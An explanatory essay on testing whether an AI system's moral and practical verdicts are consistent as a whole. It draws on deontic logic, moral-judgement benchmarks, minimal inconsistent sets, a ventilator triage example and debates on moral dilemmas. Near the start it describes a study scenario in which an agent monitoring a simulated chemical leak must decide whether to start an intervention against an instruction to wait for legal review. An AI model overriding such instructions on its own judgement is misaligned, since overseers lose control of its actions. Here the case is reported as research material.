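# Whether an AI system's normative judgements must be consistent as a whole, and how to test it

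## Normative judgements of AI systems and how they are usually scored

A normative judgement is a statement that something is required, allowed or forbidden, or that it is better or worse than something else. It can be moral, as in "you must return the deposit", or practical, as in "the earlier train is the better choice". A descriptive statement reports how things are, as in "the landlord kept the deposit". "Most tenants think that keeping it is wrong" is also descriptive, because it reports an opinion without endorsing it.

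AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) make normative judgements when they give advice, moderate content and act as agents. For example, a user whose best friend won a promotion with a colleague's work may ask a chatbot whether to tell the colleague. A content moderation system compares posts with a platform's rules and marks a post that reveals a stranger's home address as forbidden. Agents carry out tasks by operating other software, often with nobody approving each step. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put language models in charge of monitoring a simulated industrial site where a chemical leak develops. The agent is instructed to wait until a legal review is complete, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the spill spread. The agent must decide whether to enter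 the code that starts the intervention.

A verdict is the normative judgement or choice that a system makes in one case. The chatbot's answer, the moderation label and the agent's decision about the code are all verdicts. A bare choice is harder to interpret than a statement, because an agent that enters the code may be treating the intervention as required or only as allowed, and the record of its action does not show which.

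### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about duty and permission. It uses a small notation. Let p stand for a description of something a person might do, such as "you return the car by noon". Then O p means that p is obligatory, P p that p is permitted, and F p that p is forbidden. It is enough to start from one of the three, because the other two can be defined from it. The usual choice is obligation, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), which writes OB, PE and IM for the same notions. With ¬ for "not", the definitions are:

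- P p = ¬O¬p (something is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it)
- F p = O¬p (something is forbidden when there is an obligation to refrain from it)

Permission in this sense, P p, rules out only an obligation to refrain from p. In everyday speech, "you may" often suggests that a person is free to do the thing or leave it. Logicians call that "optional", which means there is no obligation either to do p or to refrain. O p does not imply p, because people can break obligations. Someone who keeps a borrowed car past noon has violated the duty to return it, but this does not contradict the statement that the duty exists.

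A set of statements entails another statement when that statement holds in every possible situation in which all members of the set hold. Suppose you must return your friend's car by noon, O p. This entails that you are forbidden not to return it by noon, F¬p. Now suppose someone also tells you that you may keep the car past noon, P¬p. By the first definition, P¬p means ¬O¬¬p, which simplifies to ¬O p because the double negation cancels. This contradicts O p because it is the negation of O p.

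A set of judgements is satisfiable, or jointly consistent, when all its members hold in at least one possible situation, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A set entails a statement exactly when adding the statement's negation makes the set unsatisfiable. A computer program can therefore test for entailment by checking whether there is any possible situation in which the whole set holds and the statement fails. If there is none, the set entails the statement.

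The definitions do not settle whether conflicting obligations contradict each other. If one rule requires you to return the car by noon and another requires you not to, the rules give O p and O¬p. Nobody can comply with both, yet neither formula is the negation of the other. Standard deontic logic, the most widely studied system, excludes the pair with a separate principle that obligations do not conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that principle as contestable, so whether some sets of norms count as contradictory depends partly on the logic one accepts.

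### Scoring one answer at a time

Evaluations of AI systems' moral judgements have mostly ignored how the judgements relate to one another. They usually use item-by-item evaluation, which means scoring each answer separately and reporting the total or average. For N answers with scores s₁, s₂, …, s_N, the average is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N. Each score depends only on one answer and the standard for that item, so the average would be the same if the N answers had come from N different systems.

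The method's advantages are that a failed item points to a specific answer a person can inspect, and that researchers can add items without rechecking the old ones. Two earlier benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) show how it works in practice.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition. In the part on everyday intuition, a model reads a first-person account and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. The examples assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have good cause to break in. In the part on duties, one person asks another to do something, such as walk a dog, and the model judges whether an excuse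 is reasonable. The excuse might be that the neighbours do not walk their dog, or that the dog had a walk half an hour ago. Hendrycks and colleagues collected examples and labels from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, mostly people paid online for small tasks, and discarded scenarios on which the labellers disagreed. They deliberately avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

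An answer scores one if it matches the human label and zero otherwise. For justice, duties and virtues, related examples form a group, and the model earns the point only if it classifies the whole group correctly. Random guessing on duties therefore scores 6.3 per cent, the chance of getting four yes-or-no answers right. The rule penalises a model that answers "reasonable" every time. It still compares each answer with its own label, and a group with one wrong answer scores the same as a group with four.

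The best model tested in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary test and 47.9 per cent on a harder set, from which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed examples with easy cues. The 71.0 is the mean of scores on five tasks, some much easier to guess than others, and it measures how often the model reproduced the labellers' judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this early work as treating morality as a prediction problem. A model can predict such judgements well and still give odd results elsewhere. RoBERTa-large, another of the 2020 models, agreed with people about which scenario was more pleasant in 79.5 per cent of pairs, yet it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000.

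Researchers still use the ETHICS items. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 67.4 per cent on 400 of them. The test measured plain accuracy without grouping the items, so this score is not comparable with the 71.0 from 2020. On the virtue items, all three models tested scored below 88.3 per cent, the score a program would get by always giving the more common answer. A low total can reflect how the labels are balanced as well as how good the judgements are.

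MoralChoice is closer to an opinion survey than to an exam. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote or generated its 1,367 scenarios for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Each scenario has two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly preferable, such as when a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate. The other 680 have no clearly preferable action, such as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life and the model must choose between refusing and assisting.

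Because language models are sensitive to wording, Scherrer and colleagues presented each scenario in six forms, combining three question styles with two orders of the actions. They sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones. Their main measure is the share of answers that favour an action, averaged over the six forms. If a model refuses to assist in nine out of ten answers under three of the forms and in five out of ten under the other three, its score for refusing is 0.7. In the clear scenarios, a high score for the preferable action means that the model agrees with common sense. The ambiguous scenarios have no right answer, and their scores together show the model's leanings.

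Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. A few, including GPT-4, clearly favoured one action even in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average split of about 80 to 20. MoralChoice also includes a measure called question-form consistency, which compares a model's answers to six wordings of the same scenario. It does not compare the answer about the dying mother with the answer to any other scenario, and the researchers cleared the model's context before every question.

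ETHICS and MoralChoice tested models that are long out of date, but the newer *MoReBench* (2025) still grades each scenario separately. For this benchmark, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, one of which concerns a friend who has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care. Each criterion names one thing that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. A language model judges which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, the reverse scores 0, and the headline result is the average over the scenarios. This tests moral reasoning in much more detail than checking whether an answer matches a label.

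The same holds for tests of whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge responses against such rules and reported an average score of 84 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the constitution written by its developer, Anthropic. The average also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI calls its own test of this kind a "low-resolution view" because it has few prompts relative to the scope of the rules.

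### Four questions about a verdict

Discussions of moral evaluation often conflate four questions that need different tests: whether a verdict is acceptable, whether it stays the same when the question is repeated, whether it is consistent with the system's other verdicts, and whether the system gives it for good reasons.

Item-by-item scores mostly measure acceptability. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer from crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 used the looser standard of whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds. Snoswell and colleagues prefer the looser standard because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, which makes the authority of a single reference answer doubtful.

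Researchers test stability by giving a model the same dilemma repeatedly or in altered forms. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 answers per dilemma to measure how much a model's verdicts vary, and also varied the dilemmas' surface details, point of view and persuasive framing. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrase alone could change the rate at which an agent took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Such instability is a fault even when each verdict is acceptable on its own. Libert and colleagues built their dilemmas so that both courses of action are defensible, so an agent that intervenes in half of its runs gives a defensible verdict every time. A perfectly stable system can still judge badly, for example by approving of cheating whenever anyone asks.

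Fit concerns verdicts on different cases, and it is hard to tell from existing counts how often anyone tests for it. Snoswell and colleagues found that 28 of the 69 papers, or 41 per cent, assess consistency in some form. Their category includes both similar scenarios and repeated queries, so at most 41 per cent of the papers compared one case with another. Verdicts that are each acceptable and stable, and so score well on the first two questions, may still be inconsistent as a set.

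The last question is why a model reaches its verdict. A model might condemn a theft because of the harm to the victim, or because the word "stole" usually goes with condemnation in its training text, and the verdict would look the same. Researchers sometimes call this the difference between moral competence and acceptable output. Of the surveyed papers, 33 required models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the stated justification was the actual basis for the verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) later found that the best models captured 89 per cent of the considerations that human experts had listed for a selection of MoReBench cases. Producing relevant considerations is a real ability, but it doesn't show whether they influence the model's verdict.

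Of the four, only fit cannot be measured by adding more items to an item-by-item evaluation, because no score in the total depends on two unrelated answers at once. But a widely used system gives many people verdicts on medicine, work, family and money, and nobody designed those verdicts as a set. Must they be consistent as a whole, or is it enough for each to be acceptable on its own? If consistency is a fair demand, how can anyone test for it?

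## Why consistency belongs to the whole set

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example of a set that is inconsistent although nothing is wrong with any single member:

- Either the train arrives at 8 or it arrives at 9.
- The train does not arrive at 8.
- The train does not arrive at 9.

Any two of these statements can be true together. For instance, if the train arrives at 9, the either-or statement is true and so is the statement that it doesn't arrive at 8. But no arrival time makes all three true.

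The statements about the train form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that they cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. Computer scientists call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the idea to find conflicts among factual claims from different documents, but the definition works equally well for normative judgements.

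Adding statements to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent, because any situation in which the larger set held would also be one in which the smaller set held. Every finite inconsistent set therefore contains at least one minimal inconsistent set, meaning one that becomes consistent if any statement is removed. Such a set can be found by going through the statements in turn and deleting each one unless deleting it would make the remaining statements consistent. The statements left at the end form a minimal inconsistent set.

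### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose that a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. One is 40 and can expect another 40 years of life if she survives. The other is 80 and can expect eight. They have the same chance of surviving on the ventilator and they arrived at the same time. Three people who do not know each other ask a chatbot about rationing in hospitals, and it gives these answers:

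- J1: No patient may get less care because of age.
- J2: The last ventilator ought to go to the patient with more years of life to gain.
- J3: Giving it to the younger patient on that ground is giving the older one less care because of age.

J1 and J2 are normative judgements. J3 is a bridge premise, a fact or classification that links two judgements. It places the action that J2 requires in the category that J1 forbids, but does not itself require or forbid anything.

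In this case the three cannot all hold. J2 requires the hospital to give the ventilator to the younger patient because she has more years to gain. Under J3, doing so gives the older patient less care because of his age, which J1 forbids. In deontic logic, let g stand for giving the ventilator to the younger patient because she has more years to gain, and d for giving the older patient less care because of his age. J2 is O g (g is obligatory), J1 is ¬P d (d is not permitted), and J3 means that g cannot happen without d. If g is obligatory, it is permitted, and if g is permitted and cannot happen without d, then d is permitted too. J2 and J3 together therefore give P d, which contradicts J1.

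The step from "obligatory" to "permitted" relies on the contestable principle that obligations do not conflict. Someone who rejects it can accept all three judgements and conclude that the hospital has two duties and cannot fulfil both. The contradiction also depends on the facts. If two ventilators were free, or if the younger patient had only a year to live, J2 would not require anything J1 forbids.

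Any two of the three judgements can be true together if the third is false, and writers on triage (sorting patients by priority) have defended positions close to each pair.

Someone who accepts J1 and J2 has to reject J3. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* comes close to this position: it allows life-years to help decide between patients who need the same ventilator, but holds that older people have, in principle, no less right to care. One extra year of life counts the same at 80 as at 30. A defender can add that a rule based on years gained would favour a healthy 60-year-old over a 30-year-old with a fatal illness, so it tracks life expectancy rather than age. A critic can reply that the rule still works against older patients most of the time. *Human rights and COVID-19 triage* counts a policy as discriminatory if it disadvantages a group such as older people, even indirectly,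 without an objective and reasonable justification. Whether J3 is true then depends on whether saving more years is such a justification.

J1 and J3 are compatible if J2 is false, and the hospital could then draw lots. *The Pandemic Allocation of Ventilators Model Penalizes Infants with Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* reports that some US states wrote guidance that avoided maximising life-years, partly because they worried about discrimination against older adults. The usual alternative is to maximise the number of lives saved, but this may not keep age out of the decision. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated several protocols, and the one based on age saved the most lives as well as the most life-years.

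Anyone who thinks that age may count can accept both J2 and J3. *Saving Limited Resources During Covid-19 Pandemic* (Piazza, 2020) quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who called age "an important factor" in deciding who receives scarce resources in a pandemic. Many members of the public seem to agree. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* cites a Swedish study in which people were willing, on average, to sacrifice thirty-five 70-year-olds to save one 30-year-old. The article also reports that the Canadian Geriatric Society thought age alone should not drive such decisions, which is similar to J1 but weaker.

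An evaluator who scores the chatbot's three answers separately, checking whether each verdict falls within reasonable bounds, could therefore pass all three. The chatbot would get a perfect average even though its answers contradict each other.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

Comparing answers two at a time improves on evaluating each one alone, but it can still miss an inconsistency in the whole set, as the ventilator case shows. He and colleagues prove that, for any whole number N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N−1)/2 statements that is inconsistent as a whole even though every pair is consistent.

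There are N variables, each with one of N−1 possible values. For every pair of variables, the set includes the statement that their values differ, which makes N(N−1)/2 statements.

Any two of the statements are consistent with each other. If they share a variable, they have the form x ≠ y and y ≠ z, and both are true when y has one value and x and z have another. If they share no variable, they have the form x ≠ y and z ≠ w, and both are true when x and z have one value and y and w have another. Either case needs only two values, and N−1 is at least 2 because N is at least 3. But the whole set is inconsistent, because making all the statements true would require N different values for the N variables, and there are only N−1.

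With N = 4, the statements could be advice about a work rota. A clinic has three shifts a day, and each of four nurses works exactly one of them. Over several weeks, different managers ask an AI system about different pairs of nurses. Each time, it answers that the two must not work the same shift, perhaps because both are trainees or because they quarrel. After six answers, it has covered every pair. The clinic can follow any two of these answers but not all six, because following all six would require four shifts.

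Checking larger groups of rules would not reveal the conflict unless a group contained all six. If the clinic ignores any one rule, it can put the two nurses that rule keeps apart on the same shift and give each of the others their own shift, so any five of the six rules are compatible. The same argument works for every N, so the full set is always a minimal inconsistent set. With N = 15, it has 105 statements, and every group of 104 or fewer is consistent.

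He and colleagues also describe a chain in which every statement matters to the result. It uses variables z₁, z₂, …, z_{N+1}, each equal to 0 or 1, and fixed numbers x₁, …, x_N, also 0 or 1. Each link in the chain is a statement of the form

z_{i+1} = z_i ⊕ x_i

where ⊕ means that the value stays the same if x_i is 0 and flips if x_i is 1. A last statement closes the chain into a loop: z_{N+1} = z₁. Going round the loop, the value flips once for every x_i that equals 1, and it must end where it began. The statements are therefore consistent exactly when the number of 1s is even. Changing any single x_i makes an even number odd or an odd number even, so it turns a consistent set into an inconsistent one or the reverse.

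A system might advise an employer on 100 requests for compassionate leave by comparing each request with the next and saying whether the two must be decided alike or differently. It also says that the last request must be decided the same way as the first. These 100 judgements are consistent if "differently" occurs an even number of times and inconsistent if it occurs an odd number of times. Even when they are inconsistent, any 99 of them are consistent, because the employer can start with a request from the missing comparison and decide the others in turn. Checking only a few of the comparisons therefore cannot reveal the inconsistency.

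These are worst cases, and they do not show how often large conflicts occur in real answers. When He and colleagues tested language models on claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, every contradiction they inserted was between two claims. Song and colleagues built one collection of question-and-answer sets, in which every inconsistent set contains a conflicting pair, and another of sentence sets, in which some inconsistent sets contain no conflicting pair. Both groups chose which conflicts to include, so we cannot use their collections to estimate how common each kind is in ordinary use.

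Checking pairs is enough when every statement affirms or denies a single basic claim, such as "the train arrives at 8". An inconsistent set of such statements always contains some claim and its denial, so a check of all pairs will find the conflict. Conflicts that appear only among three or more statements need a statement that connects several claims, such as the either-or statement in the train example or J3 in the ventilator case. A list of bare verdicts may therefore look consistent until someone adds the classifications that link them.

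A judge of consistency may also add such links without mentioning them. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, took three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but all three would require the earth's sky to be both red and blue. They asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of each pair from 0 to 10. For "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat", the models sometimes gave ratings well below 10. GPT-4 once gave a 5 and noted that the claims might imply a red sky on earth, which neither claim mentions. The low rating reflected a real inconsistency among the three claims, but it was wrong for the pair. Similarly, a model that reports a conflict between J1 and J2 may be assuming J3, so an auditor would need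 to ask the model what it is assuming before treating the pair as contradictory.

Dividing the answers into batches has a similar weakness. If an inconsistent set is split in two, the conflict may lie within one half or depend on statements from both. Suppose an audit team files J1 under discrimination and J2 and J3 under intensive care. Each file is consistent on its own, and the contradiction appears only when someone reads them together.

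### What each check can certify

A set of n answers has n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so 100 answers have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Counting subsets of every size, they have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

A perfect consistency judge (the solver, classifier or language model that does the checking) could check all 100 answers at once instead of checking every subset, because every subset of a consistent set is itself consistent. But real judges make mistakes, and a verdict of "inconsistent" does not show which answers conflict. He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have trouble with functions like the one in the leave example, though they add that this research sets no direct limit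 on language models as judges. Their repair algorithm searches for small conflicts without listing all the subsets.

| What the judge checks | Checks for 100 answers | What it means if every check passes | What it means if one check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 100 | No answer contradicts itself | The whole set is inconsistent |
| Every pair | 4,950 | No minimal inconsistent set has one or two members | The whole set is inconsistent |
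| Every triple | 161,700 | No minimal inconsistent set has three members or fewer | The whole set is inconsistent |
| The whole set at once | 1 | The set is consistent | The set is inconsistent, but the source is unknown |

The table assumes that the judge is always right and that every check includes the relevant background facts. If the judge can make mistakes, pairwise checking becomes less reliable as the set grows because, as Song and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one alarm rises with the number of comparisons. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a conflict in 1 per cent of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so if all the pairs are consistent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36 per cent. With 100 answers, which form 4,950 pairs, the auditor should expect about 50 false alarms.

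The checks in the first row test only whether an answer contradicts itself. An ordinary item score tests whether each answer is acceptable, and it guarantees joint consistency only if the reference answers are jointly consistent and the system matches every one of them. A score of 99 out of 100 is not enough, because the one deviating answer may contradict some of the others. A perfect score is not enough either if the standard allows several reasonable verdicts per question, as J1 and J2 show, or if the reference answers are majority labels that contradict each other.

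An average over pairs can also mislead. If a system passes 99 per cent of 4,950 pair checks and the judge is right each time, about 50 pairs conflict and the whole set is inconsistent. The percentage may still be useful for comparing two systems, but it does not measure how close a system is to joint consistency, because those conflicts might involve 100 different answers or might all involve one bad answer and disappear if it were removed.

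### Stability and accuracy are different properties

Researchers often use "consistency" to mean stability. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) describes moral consistency as keeping to non-contradictory values across different types of situations, but tests only similar contexts. The researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions and collected answers from 11 models. For every answer, a model wrote a "rule of thumb", a short principle that the answer seems to follow. The SaGE score measures how similar these rules are across paraphrases of the same question. The highest score for the answers themselves was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test never compares answers to different questions, so it measures stability under rewording.

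More recent models give fairly stable verdicts, at least in small tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each worded in two ways. With or without extended reasoning, every model reached the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios, though ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. Stability also depends on the kind of rewording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four older models changed 7.5 per cent of their verdicts after small surface edits, which is within the range of how often they change their verdicts when the same question is repeated. They changed 24.3 per cent when the narrator's point of view was changed.

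A chatbot that gives J1, J2 and J3 however the questions are worded is completely stable, but its answers contradict each other every time. *CAPE* (2025), which tests language models with personality questionnaires, offers some evidence that real models can also be stable without being jointly consistent. The models responded alike to items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but had trouble giving opposite responses to opposed items, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would show this pattern.

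Bonagiri and colleagues compared accuracy with consistency by applying SaGE to two benchmarks with known answers. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Across nine models, they found no significant correlation between accuracy and consistency, and concluded that the two are "independent problems". On TruthfulQA, Falcon-7B was the most consistent model, with a SaGE score of 0.577, but it was right only 34 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B was right 57 per cent of the time, with a lower SaGE score of 0.421.

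This result doesn't establish that consistency and accuracy are independent, because nine small models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. On HellaSwag, the four most accurate models were also the four most consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) later tested 34 models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks, none of them about morality. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Some gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording. Among larger models, the correlation was positive, at 0.79. Consistency and accuracy are thus separate properties that may rise together as models improve, and measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

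Forcing a model to be more uniform does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points when researchers constrained models to one ethical framework. Keeping to one framework is also different from reaching compatible verdicts, since a model can use several frameworks and still do that.

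If correct judgements cannot contradict each other, then a set of correct judgements is consistent. But a consistent set is not necessarily correct, because judgements can fit together and all be wrong. He et al. give the same warning about factual claims, where an inconsistency may also reflect a legitimate disagreement between sources.

On the same assumption, an inconsistency reveals an error even when nobody knows the correct answers. At least one of J1, J2 and J3 must be false in the ventilator case, whichever moral theory is right. If an audit finds ten minimal inconsistent sets, no two of which share a judgement, the system has made at least ten mistakes, although the audit alone cannot show which judgements are wrong.

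## When norms contradict each other

Statements are usually called consistent if they could all be true together. This definition works for train times, because a train either arrives at 8 or it does not. It applies less clearly to norms such as "no patient may get less care because of age", since some philosophers deny that such sentences are true or false at all. Philosophers who think they are true or false can still disagree about whether two duties contradict each other when nobody could fulfil both. An auditor who reports a contradiction in a chatbot's moral answers therefore needs an account of what makes norms contradictory, because the same answers can be consistent under one account and contradictory under another.

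### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1937–38 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised a puzzle about commands. The command "return this book by Friday" seems to follow from the command "return all borrowed books by Friday" and the fact that this book is borrowed. But an inference is usually defined as valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and commands are neither true nor false. So either the usual definition is too narrow or this reasoning is not logic. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, notes that the logician David Makinson called this "a fundamental problem of deontic logic".

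Consistency has the same problem. "Return the book" seems to clash with "keep the book" but not with "pay the fine". But if a consistent set is one whose members could all be true, no set of commands is consistent, because commands cannot be true.

How far the puzzle applies to morality depends on one's view of moral language. Non-cognitivists hold that ethical sentences lack truth values (see the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics*), so they face the puzzle for every moral judgement. Someone who thinks that moral judgements are true or false can apply the ordinary definition to them, but the puzzle remains for AI systems because they also work with plain instructions, such as "remove posts that reveal a home address", which nobody would call true or false.

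Hilpinen describes two solutions that Jørgensen suggested. The first is to replace truth in the definition with a similar property, such as being in force. A set of norms would then be consistent if all of them could be in force at once. The second is to define validity indirectly, through true-or-false statements related to the commands. For example, the command "Return the book" is matched with the statement "you return the book". A set of commands is then consistent if the matching statements could all be true together, which means that somebody could carry out all the commands.

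The indirect method depends on which statements one picks. They could also be reports about a body of rules, such as "the library requires you to return the book". *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* argues that no logic of imperatives exists and that a logic of such reports is enough to explain how we reason with commands. But the reports can be consistent even when the rules conflict. If a badly drafted code both requires and forbids returning the book, then "the code requires it" and "the code forbids it" are both true. Similarly, an auditor can truthfully report that a chatbot gave the three ventilator answers J1, J2 and J3. That report is consistent whatever the answers contain, so the audit has to examine what they require.

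Hilpinen's own solution treats laying down a rule and reporting it as two uses of one proposition, such as "readers must return books by Friday". A librarian with the authority to lay down the rule makes the proposition true by saying it. When a reader repeats it to a friend, it is true or false depending on the library's rules. Norms then have the same logical relations as the propositions they contain. *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) discusses a more radical proposal from Carlos Alchourrón and Antonio Martino, who denied in 1990 that logic must rest on truth. They took the relation "follows from" as basic, so that norms can have a logic without truth values.

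Input/output logic uses a similar idea. It treats a norm as a rule that takes a fact as input and produces an obligation as output, and one can calculate the output without asking whether the rule is true. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a wide family of logics and distinguishes several kinds of permission. The simplest is negative permission, which exists when no norm forbids the act. If "you may keep the car" states only a negative permission, it is false whenever a norm forbids keeping the car. If the sentence instead grants a permission, the code contains both that permission and the prohibition, and the two conflict.

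An auditor can look for conflicts without settling this debate, but the debate affects what a conflict proves. If norms can be true or false, at least one of J1, J2 and J3 must be false. If they cannot, the conflict shows only that nobody could comply with all of them, or that they could not all be in force together, and the system should withdraw or qualify at least one.

### The argument that moral dilemmas are contradictions

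In a moral dilemma, someone has a duty to do each of two things and can do either of them, but cannot do both. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who wanted to fight the Germans after they had killed his brother in 1940. His mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out an argument that cases like this lead to a contradiction. Applied to the student, it has five premises:

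1. He ought to stay with his mother.
2. He ought to join the fight.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both together (the agglomeration principle).
5. If he ought to do something, he can do it ("ought implies can").

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that he ought to both stay and fight. Premise 5 then implies that he can do both, which contradicts premise 3. In symbols, with C for "can", O A and O B imply O(A ∧ B), which implies C(A ∧ B), but premise 3 is ¬C(A ∧ B).

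The five premises form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that they cannot all be true but any four of them can. Anyone who believes the student faces a real dilemma must therefore give up agglomeration or "ought implies can".

Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). One of his cases is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the army to Troy. On Williams's view, Agamemnon has both duties and could fulfil either one. Circumstances prevent him from fulfilling both, and he has no third duty to fulfil both.

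The price is that everyday reasoning about duties relies on agglomeration. Suppose a clinic must contact a patient by phone or by email, and its privacy rules forbid email. Everyone would conclude that the clinic must phone, but reaching that conclusion involves combining two separate duties. Bas van Fraassen, who also rejected the general principle in 1973, considered keeping it for duties that are compatible with each other. Van der Torre and Tan analyse the difficulty that follows, which takes four steps:

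- Suppose that O p and O¬p both hold, so there is a real conflict.
- From O p it seems to follow that O(p ∨ q), where ∨ means "or" and q is anything at all, because doing p is one way of doing p or q.
- "p or q" is compatible with "not p", so the restricted principle combines the two into O((p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p).
- The only way to fulfil that duty is to do q, so O q holds.

A hospital with two conflicting duties about a ventilator would thus also have a duty to close its car park and a duty to keep it open. To avoid this result, a defender of the restricted principle must also limit the step from p to "p or q".

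Giving up agglomeration does not solve the problem either, because another argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not rely on it. This argument uses a transfer principle: if doing one thing necessarily brings about another, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second. Since the student cannot both join the fight and stay with his mother, his duty to join is also a duty not to stay. But he also has a duty to stay, and a second principle, deontic consistency, rules out having a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Williams's defenders usually answer by rejecting the transfer principle, which has odd results. You ought to help an injured traveller, and you can do so only if the traveller is injured, but it does not seem to follow that the traveller ought to be injured. Few want to reject deontic consistency. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought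 that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead took dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". On their view, the student really has a duty that he cannot fulfil. This preserves the sense that he will fail someone whatever he does, but it weakens the connection between duty and advice, because a person who learns that she ought to do two incompatible things still does not know what to do.

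Defenders of prima facie duties deny premise 1 or premise 2. A prima facie duty, a term from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), is a consideration that makes an act a duty unless something weightier overrides it. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The duty to return it gives way to the duty to protect others from harm, so the considerations conflict, but the man has only one final duty. Ross did not think these duties could be put in a fixed ranking, because preventing a slight harm may matter less than keeping an important promise.

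This approach has most difficulty when a single principle produces both duties. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother that she may save one of her two children, and that both will die if she refuses to choose. She has the same duty to each child, so neither duty overrides the other. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist reply that her final duty is to save one child or the other, just as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either. This reply is a coherent account of what she should do, but it is less clear that it adequately accounts for the experience of a parent who will always think that she failed one of her children.

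The prima facie reading has a different drawback when applied to an AI system's answers, because it can hide conflicts between them. If J1 means only that age is a strong reason against giving a patient less care, and J2 means only that years gained are a strong reason for priority, the two are compatible, and the chatbot's answers don't settle who should get the ventilator. That may be a fair reading of a general answer. But an auditor who adds "other things being equal" to every answer will never find a conflict, even between two answers that users took as instructions. The reading needs support from the system's own answers, such as mentions of exceptions or a weighing of the reasons when somebody described a particular case.

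### Marcus's test: could anyone obey all the rules?

In a 1980 paper, Ruth Barcan Marcus asked about rules in general rather than a single case. By her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, rules are consistent if there is at least one possible world (a complete way things could have been) where people could obey all of them, whatever happened there. Rules can therefore be consistent even if they produce dilemmas in our world, as long as there is another possible world where they never conflict.

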